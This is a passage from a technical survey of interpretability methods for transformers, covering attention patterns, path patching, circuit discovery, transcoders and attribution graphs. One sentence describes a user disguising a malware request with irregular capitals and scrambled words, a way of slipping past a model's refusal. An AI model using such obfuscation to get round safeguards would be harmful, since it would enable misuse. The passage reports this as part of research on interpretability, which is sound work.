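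Researchers also classify heads by role, sometimes without using attention weights. They identify previous-token heads from attention weights, but Elhage and colleagues tested for copying using a one-layer model's parameters. For each head, they multiplied the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices into a single token-to-token matrix and checked whether its eigenvalues were mostly positive. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that attending to a token tends to raise that token's own logit. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads, though the researchers caution that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies.

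A third approach uses the words that a head's output favours. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who looked for the vocabulary directions that best account for each head's output. They suppressed 32 heads associated with toxic language, which reduced toxic generations by 34–51% across benchmarks, far more than suppressing random heads did. This procedure doesn't use attention maps, but it requires each head to produce a separate output that the analyst can compare with the vocabulary and rescale.

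### Attention patterns at scale

People have usually inspected attention maps a few at a time. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) automated this for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They cut every Java file to 256 tokens, so each head produced a 256 × 256 grid of weights whatever the model's width. They trained an image model on 72 million of these grids to fill in the hidden half of each one. The image model worked only after they took logarithms of the weights, because a few tokens received most of the attention.

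The researchers used the image model to sort each head's patterns into clusters. Some clusters showed familiar diagonals or vertical stripes, and others contained nested squares that the team had not seen described before. The squares did not appear on random tokens, which suggests they depend on structure in the code. Some heads produced many different patterns, so a role assigned from a few attention maps may not describe what the head does on other inputs.

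A classifier then predicted from the clusters alone whether the model would complete a piece of code correctly. Half the completions were correct, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier was 55% to 60% accurate for several tasks, including variable names and text strings, and just over 70% accurate for line endings in the largest model. The patterns therefore contain some information about whether a completion will be correct, but not much for most tasks.

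Katzy and colleagues next switched off the heads that had mattered most to the classifier. For line endings, they tested 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. The best setting produced a net gain of 271 correct completions, or about 13.6% of the total. Accuracy rose when they switched off heads whose patterns had predicted failure, but also when they switched off a few heads whose patterns had predicted success. The classifier's scores therefore helped find influential heads but did not show whether a head was helping.

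Removing too many heads made every originally correct completion wrong. For line endings in the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this took removing 400 heads linked to success or 200 linked to failure. Removing random heads reduced accuracy only gradually. The researchers suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits and that accuracy collapses when the last working circuit breaks, but they have not tested this.

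### Which claims need the weights?

| Claim | Are attention weights needed? | What else is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| At this layer, the head copied mostly from position s | Yes | The size of each source's vector |
| Position s raised this logit through this head | Yes | An additive stream and a fixed final scale |
| The answer came from input token s | Not necessarily, and they are never enough | A test that changes the token |
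| The head's output favours this word | No | An additive stream |
| The behaviour depends on this head | No | A head that can be switched off separately |

The weights can also show where information did not come from. If every head in a layer gives position s zero weight at position t, no information moved directly from s to t in that layer. This conclusion depends on attention being the only route between positions. In a hybrid model, a recurrent layer can carry the same information forward without computing softmax weights, so the attention layers' weights can't rule out a transfer across the whole network. Ablating a head in one of the hybrid's attention layers still measures how much the output depends on that head.

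## What does path patching assume about the connections between components?

Ablating a head shows whether the model's output depends on it, but not which later components carry the effect. A previous-token head might matter because an induction head uses its output, or because some other component does. Researchers test a single connection with path patching, a restricted form of activation patching.

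### Replacing a whole activation

Activation patching overwrites an activation with its value from a run on a second prompt, which differs from the first in the information under study. Everything downstream responds to the new value. The result is the change in a score, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one:

effect = score(patched run) − score(original run)

The overwritten activation can be a whole residual vector, one head's output or a single neuron.

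The source of the replacement activation determines what a path patching experiment tests. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". The model gave an 88.1% probability to a number coming next. Replacing the activation of one head in layer 5 with its activation from a run with random noise on the input number lowered this to 82.5%, while using its activation from a run with a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. The researchers suggest that the head helps to recognise that a number is present, whichever number it is. The swap between two numbers doesn't test this role, because a number is present in both runs, but the noise experiment does.

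*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found a similar effect when it patched activations in Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. The probability fell most for patches in the middle and late layers. It fell less when the activations were taken from numbers, probably because the prompt already called for a number and the patch replaced one number-like vector with another.

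### Restricting the patch to one connection

In a transformer, every later component can read what a head adds to the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these readers. The researcher chooses a sender and a receiver, and lets only the receiver see the replaced value:

1. Run the corrupted prompt, which lacks the information of interest, and record the sender's output, A′.
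2. Run the clean prompt and record the output of every component, including the sender's output, A.
3. Rebuild the receiver's input from the clean outputs, with A′ in place of A.
4. Run the receiver on that input, insert its new output into the clean run, and let the later components respond.
5. Compare the score with that of the unaltered clean run.

Step 3 assumes that the residual stream is a plain sum, so the researcher can take the receiver's clean input before normalisation, subtract A, add A′ and leave every other term alone. The receiver then normalises the new sum, so path patching doesn't need the fixed scale that direct logit attribution does. The model's code keeps only the running total. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers draw connections between non-adjacent layers because the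 residual stream is additive, although the software never computes those connections separately.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method from single connections to complete routes through a network. They rewrite the calculation so that each component that uses a value gets its own copy of whatever produced it. For a residual network with two blocks, f_0 and f_1, this gives

output = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

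In an ordinary run, all four copies of x are equal. Setting only x_3 to the corrupted input tests the route through both blocks. Each extra block doubles the number of routes, so the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small give about 16.8 million routes, without splitting attention into heads and positions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends starting with large pieces, such as whole residual vectors, and using path patching last.

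### A worked example

Take a network with an input x = 1 and two components, A and C. A is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C reads the sum of x and A:

C = relu(x + A − 1)

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the clean run C is 2, and the output x + A + C is 5.

A reaches the output directly and through C. Patching only the direct connection gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Patching only the connection to C makes C zero, which gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Patching A everywhere gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Each connection has an effect of −2, and the two effects add up to the total effect of −4.

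Now let the last step multiply, so that the output is (x + A) × C. The table compares the two networks.

| Patch | x + A + C | Change | (x + A) × C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | | 6 | |
| A to output only | 3 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| A to C only | 3 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| A everywhere | 1 | −4 | 0 | −6 |

In the second network, the separate effects add up to −10 but the total effect is −6, because once the patch has made C zero, changing the other factor makes no difference. All three measurements are correct, but the researcher can't treat the two connections' effects as shares of the total effect.

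The same thing can happen inside a transformer. Its residual stream is a plain sum, so a researcher can replace one term at a time, but the effects of those replacements may not add up because the receivers are not linear. Suppose that A and B are both 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and that a neuron computes relu(A + B − 1), which is 3 in the clean run. Patching either one lowers the neuron to 1, a change of −2. Patching both lowers it to 0, a change of −3 instead of −4. Attention also multiplies its weights by its value vectors, so a sender that affects both can produce the kind of interaction seen in the second network.

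Effects can also cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a block whose output is roughly −x, which erases x from the stream. Patching either x or the block's output alone changes the result, but patching both changes almost nothing.

The result for a connection depends on which other components the researcher freezes at their clean values. Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLPs respond. If C in the first network is an MLP, their procedure includes A's effect through C in the direct effect and gives −4, whereas freezing C gives −2. Two published "direct effects" are therefore comparable only if the researchers froze the same components. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which defines path patching formally, lists the frozen components as part of the experiment, alongside the senders and receivers.

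### The GPT-2 small circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the average difference was 3.56. The corrupted prompts kept the sentence pattern but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

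The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first patched the connection from each head to the final residual vector and found "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. They then patched the connections into those heads' queries and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The values of these four heads depended on earlier heads that detect the repeated name, including induction heads. The induction heads' keys depended in turn on previous-token heads.

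Wang and colleagues tested the finished 26-head circuit by mean-ablating all the other heads, using averages over the corrupted prompts. The mean logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. They also predicted that the model would make more errors if both names appeared twice. When they added the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. This supports the explanation based on repetition, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

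They reported several gaps in the circuit themselves. Removing the main name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the results differed by up to 3.09 for some sets of heads, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing parts that the model could use. They also left all the MLPs running. The model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and the circuit doesn't explain what those MLPs contribute.

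Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues criticised the 87% figure because it compares two averages. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its average matches the model's exactly, but it is wrong on every prompt. They measured the discrepancy on each example and then averaged. On their scale, 100% means the proposed paths reproduce the original loss on every example, and 0% means the paths do no better than the assumption that the induction heads are irrelevant.

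They applied this test to the standard account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model, and it scored 28.2%. Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6%, and letting the heads use up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also promoted words merely because they had appeared earlier, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The heads did use the simple mechanism, but it explained much less of their behaviour than the usual description suggests.

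A high score still doesn't prove that the list of paths is complete. If five identical components decide an output by majority vote, any three of them are enough to reproduce it.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with every connection in the graph and visits the components from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces the value of each incoming connection in turn with its corrupted value. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC keeps that connection corrupted. The remaining connections form the circuit.

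The researchers tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But its results depended heavily on the settings. On small transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It also tended to miss heads that lower the right answer's logit.

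ACDC removes connections one at a time, so when two connections are redundant, the one it keeps depends on which it tests first. Suppose an output is the larger of A and B, and both are 2. Corrupting A to a lower value leaves the output at 2, so ACDC discards A. Corrupting B then changes the output, so ACDC keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Either circuit reproduces the output but omits the network's other way of producing it.

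ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If e is the value sent along a connection in the clean run and e′ its corrupted value, then

effect ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂score/∂e

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduces edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, and part of its speed depends on the residual stream being additive. Because a receiving component's input is a sum, a small change in any incoming term has the same effect as an equal change in the total, so one gradient at the receiver can be used for all its incoming connections.

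The estimate is exact for both connections in the first worked example. It is wrong if A's corrupted value is −3 instead of 0. C cannot fall below zero, so the real effect through C is still −2, but the estimate extends C's gradient below zero and gives −5. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were also too large, typically about twice the effects measured by real patching, and correlated weakly with them (R² = 0.27). The worst errors involved connections from the embeddings.

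Syed and colleagues' method nevertheless matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Uncertainty about the hand-made circuits weakens this evidence. Conmy and colleagues warn that researchers probably included unnecessary connections and missed important ones, and the hand-made circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 connections. Syed and colleagues recommend using gradients to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

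KL divergence from the unpatched model is at its minimum, zero, before any patching, so its gradient there is zero and every connection appears unimportant. Attribution patching therefore needs another score, such as a logit difference.

### Circuit discovery in 2025 and 2026

A common improvement, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted runs. In the example with a corrupted value of −3, C responds to A for only two-fifths of the way from 2 to −3, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives the correct effect of −2. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) used EAP-IG for all its circuit experiments because real patching requires a separate run for each component and example.

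Barez and colleagues describe several newer methods. PEAP treats connections between different token positions separately. Others use gradient descent to learn which connections the model can lose. These usually find smaller circuits, but the result can depend on training settings such as the learning rate. Researchers have also adapted EAP-IG to single prompts, because the model may use different parts for each complex request.

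None of these methods has removed the gaps that Wang and colleagues found. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They attribute this partly to redundant pathways. The MIB benchmark now compares discovery methods across tasks by how faithfully their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

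Researchers still use direct patching for narrower questions. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer whose answer depended on three quantities, D, N and B. Ablation had already shown that the route from one of D's token positions to the output positions mattered. The experiment then replaced the keys and values supplied along this route with those from a donor prompt. The model's answer changed to the donor's only when the two prompts differed in D, which shows that the route carried information about D but not about N or B.

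### What the network must provide

Zhang and colleagues list causal mediation analysis, which includes activation patching, among the methods that the additive stream supports. But patching a whole activation requires only a vector that the researcher can overwrite and a corresponding vector from another run. The vector could come from a network without residual connections or from a recurrent memory. Researchers have studied indirect object identification in Mamba.

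Patching a connection requires that each sender's contribution to the receiver's input be separable from the others. In a network without residual connections, the third block receives only the second block's output, so there is no direct connection from the first block to patch. Architectures can also provide direct connections without adding outputs together. If each block received a list of all earlier outputs, a researcher could replace one entry. If another component first combined the outputs non-linearly, the researcher could recompute that combination for a single receiver, but the path would then run through the combining component, and the path's effect would depend on the other senders.

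The graph must also have no cycles. Path patching computes the sender before the receiver, and ACDC needs an order in which to visit the components. If A feeds C and C feeds A, neither comes first. A researcher can remove the cycle by treating each run of a component as a separate component, but "A to C" then refers to several connections, each with its own effect.

Finally, the graph must stay the same across the runs. A sender absent from the corrupted run has no A′ to supply, and in a mixture-of-experts model the patch itself can change which components are active. The positions must also correspond, which is why Wang and colleagues used only single-token names.

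## What do sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs assume?

Path patching treats a whole attention head or MLP as one component, but each usually takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Neurons are smaller, yet many also respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train sparse dictionaries, which describe a network's activity in terms of learned features. A feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and only a small share of features are active on any one token.

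The structure that a dictionary needs from the network depends on which vectors it takes in and which it has to predict.

| Method | Input | Prediction | What the network must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One vector | The same vector | A vector to record |
| Crosscoder | Several vectors | The same vectors | A way to match the vectors up |
| Transcoder | A layer's input | The layer's output | A layer with a clear input and output |
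| Cross-layer transcoder | Every layer's input | Every MLP's output | An additive stream and an ordered, finite list of layers |

### Dictionaries of vectors

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

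‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term measures how far the output is from x. The second favours explanations that use few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Implementations usually also fix the length of each output direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The method assumes that a sum of a few directions from a fixed list can approximate each activation vector. It doesn't refer to layers, attention or a residual stream. Even when the assumption holds, the features may not match the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes with "during". No feature in their dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder, was active on all twelve. Features also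 seemed to become narrower as the dictionary grew.

A crosscoder finds features that several vectors share. For vectors x¹ to xⁿ,

f = ReLU(Σ_k W_enc^k x^k + b_enc)

x̂^k = W_dec^k f + b_dec^k

loss = Σ_k ‖x^k − x̂^k‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_k ‖W_dec,i^k‖

Each feature has one activation but a separate output direction for each vector. The penalty includes the lengths of these directions, which show where the feature is present. The vectors can come from different layers, from two models reading the same text, or from the parallel streams of an mHC model. The vectors must correspond, normally by belonging to the same token, but the network doesn't have to add them together.

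### Predicting what a layer computes

Autoencoders trained on either side of an MLP describe what went in and what came out, but not how the MLP turned one into the other. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP itself. If x is the MLP's input, then

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder only in its training target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this change in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to look for connections that hold on every input. The strength of a connection between two autoencoder features varies from prompt to prompt, because an MLP's response to a small change depends on the rest of its input. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some feature after it, but it wouldn't show whether English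 surnames activate the later feature too.

Between transcoders, feature i in one layer contributes this amount to feature j in a later layer at the same token:

z_i · (d_i · e_j)

Here d_i is the output direction of feature i, and e_j is the input direction of feature j, a row of the encoder matrix. The activation z_i depends on the prompt, but the dot product of d_i and e_j does not, so a researcher can compute it from the weights alone. Replacing d_i with token embeddings shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of surnames, mostly Polish.

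A transcoder can be trained on any layer whose input and output can be recorded, but the formula for connections also needs the additive stream, because it assumes that d_i reaches the later layer as a separate term in a sum. If later layers drop or mix earlier outputs, the transcoder still predicts its MLP's output correctly, but the dot product no longer measures the connection.

The order of attention and the MLP within a layer makes no difference to training a transcoder. The Pythia models compute both from the same input instead of one after the other, and Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on two of them. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features to be interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an autoencoder trained on the MLP's inputs. The difference is too small to favour transcoders, but the result suggests that predicting the MLP's output doesn't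 make the features harder to understand.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoders to a model of biological cells instead of a language model. That model is also a transformer, so the experiment tests the method on a new kind of data but not on a new architecture.

### Transcoders for expert layers

A mixture-of-experts layer has a clear input and output too. Its output is

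y = Σ_e g_e(x) · E_e(x)

where the sum covers the experts that the router selected, E_e(x) is an expert's output and g_e(x) is the router's weight for that expert. This leaves a researcher with a choice about what the transcoder should replace.

One transcoder could replace the whole mixture-of-experts layer, but its features would then have to approximate the router as well as the experts, and its activations would not show which experts had run. The layer may also be hard to approximate, because a tiny change in its input x can replace one expert with another and make the output jump, whereas a ReLU transcoder's output changes continuously.

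Training a separate transcoder for each expert would let the analysis show which expert each contribution came from. The researcher would hold the router's selection and weights at their values from the run, so if an expert had weight 0.7, the contributions of all its features would be multiplied by 0.7. The connections would stay linear, but the analysis would not explain why the router chose that expert. Training would also need more text, because if the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert receives on average one token in 32.

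Both designs fit the grade "adapted" because the substitute can still support claims about the layer once the researcher has decided how to treat routing. Both are harder to interpret than a substitute for an ordinary MLP.

### Cross-layer transcoders

In many models, the residual vector grows in length from layer to layer, so normalisation shrinks older contributions relative to newer ones. Layers may therefore repeat a feature to keep it readable. Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer and, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

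A cross-layer transcoder can replace such a chain with features in a single layer. Each feature takes its input from one layer but contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_(k≤l) W_dec^(k→l) a^k

Here x^l is the residual stream at layer l, and ŷ^l is the prediction of the MLP's output y^l. JumpReLU returns zero for values below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss is

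Σ_l ‖ŷ^l − y^l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^l‖ · a_i^l)

where ‖W_dec,i^l‖ is the length of all the feature's output directions joined into one vector. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The constant c controls how soon this happens.

There is one decoder matrix for each pair of layers with k ≤ l, or 153 matrices for 17 MLPs. Researchers therefore need to know the number and order of the layers in advance. The method also relies on the additive stream to connect features. The direct influence of one feature on another depends on the sum of all the output directions the first has written before the second takes its input.

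Training these dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and each model requires its own. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a dictionary of 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Published tools reduce the rest of the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the results.

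### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contributed to an output token. Its nodes are those features, the input tokens' embeddings, the output logits and a set of error terms. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales.
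2. Replace each MLP's output with the cross-layer transcoder's prediction.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the MLP's real output minus the predicted output.
5. Compute the linear effect of each node on every later node.
6. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

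Step 4 makes the activations and logits match the original model exactly on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, since the error terms would produce it even with a poor transcoder.

Every remaining route between two features is linear after step 3. It passes along the residual stream, through the value and output matrices of attention heads, or through a combination of the two. The edge from feature s to feature t is

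edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the sum over all these routes. Researchers compute the sums with a backward pass that treats the attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP outputs as constants.

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 3, its output direction has a dot product of 0.4 with a later feature's input direction, and the normalisation scale is 1. If both features are at the same token, the edge along the residual stream is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the later feature is at another token, the signal has to pass through attention. A head with a fixed attention weight of 0.5 and an OV map that preserves the dot product gives an edge of 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If both features are at the same token and such a head attends to that token with weight 0.5, the signal takes both routes and the edge is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8.

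The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before JumpReLU, but removing one edge can switch the feature off. For example, if two edges contribute 1.2 and 0.6 to a feature with a threshold of 1.5, the feature is active because its input is 1.8. Removing either edge would leave the input below the threshold and silence the feature.

Building an attribution graph depends on more parts of the transformer architecture than training the dictionary does. Step 3 holds attention weights fixed, so the model must have them, and summing over routes requires an additive stream and layers ordered without cycles. Replacing the cross-layer transcoder with per-layer transcoders, or even the original neurons, doesn't remove these requirements.

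Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand. In the graph for a made-up organisation's acronym, for instance, three separate features responded to the word "digital", but only the word's initial D mattered.

### How often the graphs are informative

Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute for an 18-layer research model without error terms or fixed attention. With their largest dictionary, which had 10 million features, it predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure isn't a match rate for ordinary text.

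The dictionary's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% on a normalised scale, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. Errors can also hide the computation being studied. When a user disguised a request for malware with irregular capitals and scrambled words, almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to the words that caused it.

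Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their case studies show what the method can find but not how often it works.

In one successful case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features to features that promote "Austin". When researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This supports the interpretation that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model appears to use a shortcut as well.

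For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last column. But suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, although adding 6 to itself would have given 92. These results are better evidence that the model handles the last digit and the size separately than that it adds the remaining digit to itself.

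### Explaining where attention went

As in the earlier induction example, a graph built with fixed attention weights doesn't show why a head read from a particular position. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but didn't show why the model chose that word over any other. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

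Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention with pairs of features. Before the softmax, and apart from a constant factor, a head's score for two positions is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the vectors at the position that attends and the position it attends to, and W_QK combines the query and key matrices. If sparse autoencoders rewrite both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

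score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with biases and errors

The activations at the two positions are a_i and b_j, and the v's are feature directions. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the pairs by size and look at the largest.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge in an attribution graph. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and computed edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no route along an edge passes through more than one head. This meant giving up the linear treatment of MLPs that transcoders provide, so an edge through an MLP may describe only the prompt on which they measured it.

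On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important attention heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This explanation is more detailed than the standard account of induction heads.

The method also revealed an unexpected way in which the model checks statements. When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour was right, and others if it was wrong. Replacing yellow features with red ones on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

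A pair's contribution explains the score but not the attention weight, because the softmax compares scores across positions. A full explanation of the weight also has to cover why the other positions scored lower, and researchers still look for those reasons by hand. Rotary position embeddings complicate this further by changing the query and key calculation according to position, so part of the score depends on information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues expect the approach to extend to all common forms of attention they know of.

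*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the query and key space directly into interpretable parts, so it still requires a model with queries and keys. Because the attention score is linear in the query, the method can attribute a share of the score to each part and measure how much remains unexplained.

### When a substitute gets the right output the wrong way

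A transcoder is trained to match an MLP's outputs, but it can do so through a different computation. Suppose an MLP activates a feature only when two properties are present, and the two always appear together in the training text. A transcoder that detects only one of them would make no errors in training, but it would wrongly activate the feature on text that has that property alone.

Training can also favor cross-layer transcoders that depart from the original mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model with a known Boolean computation, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits.

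Training can lead a cross-layer transcoder to skip a step that the original network computes. Suppose a network's first MLP outputs p = relu(x), and its second takes p and outputs q = 2p. A faithful substitute would use one feature in each layer, but a cross-layer transcoder can produce both outputs from a single feature in layer 1. Both solutions fit perfectly. At x = 1, the sparsity penalty is tanh(c) + tanh(2c) for the faithful solution and about tanh(2.24c) for the shortcut. The second is smaller for every positive c, so training pushes the transcoder toward the shortcut.

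A researcher can distinguish the faithful substitute from the shortcut by setting p to zero after the first MLP. This makes q fall to zero in the original network and in the faithful substitute. In the shortcut, q doesn't change, because the layer 1 feature has already supplied its value of 2.

Something similar may happen in real models. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

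They hope that training on varied text, and requiring a match at every layer, will limit such differences. To check, they removed features one at a time from the original model on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. But some agreement is guaranteed, because the experiment adds a feature's output direction to the same stream that the graph uses to calculate direct effects. Effects that pass through an intermediate feature and changes in the model's final output are better tests.

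A broader test is to apply the same disturbance to the original model and the substitute, then compare how their internal vectors change. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The researchers suspect that the substitute's fixed normalisation scales are partly responsible, since the original model's scales can change in response to the disturbance. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for effects that span a few layers than for those that span many.

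Per-layer transcoders did not clearly do better on this test. Their similarity scores were about the same. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but errors in the largest transcoders accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Removing the cross-layer connections avoids one kind of shortcut, but it doesn't make the substitute faithful.

Researchers can also test a substitute on a behaviour whose circuit they already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies cross-layer transcoders to the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small, a year-completion task that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. The known circuit for this task relies heavily on MLPs, which the transcoders replace. Researchers can detect a wrong mechanism directly this way, but only for behaviours that someone has already explained by other means.

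## Which methods need the least from the architecture?

Some interpretability methods need only a vector to read, a gradient to compute or a weight matrix to split, so they run on almost any neural network. A transcoder, by contrast, needs a layer to imitate, and an attribution graph needs attention weights and an additive stream. The first group still has requirements, and some of its least demanding methods support only weak conclusions.

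### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation vector h. For a yes-or-no property it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher records activations on labelled examples, trains w and b to predict the labels, and measures accuracy on other examples. The network itself stays fixed. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to papers from 2015 onwards, which looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in a layer's activations.

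A linear probe works only if the information is present in the vector and linearly readable. Suppose two coordinates each hold 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on those coordinates can get at most three of the four cases right, even though the coordinates completely determine the label. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

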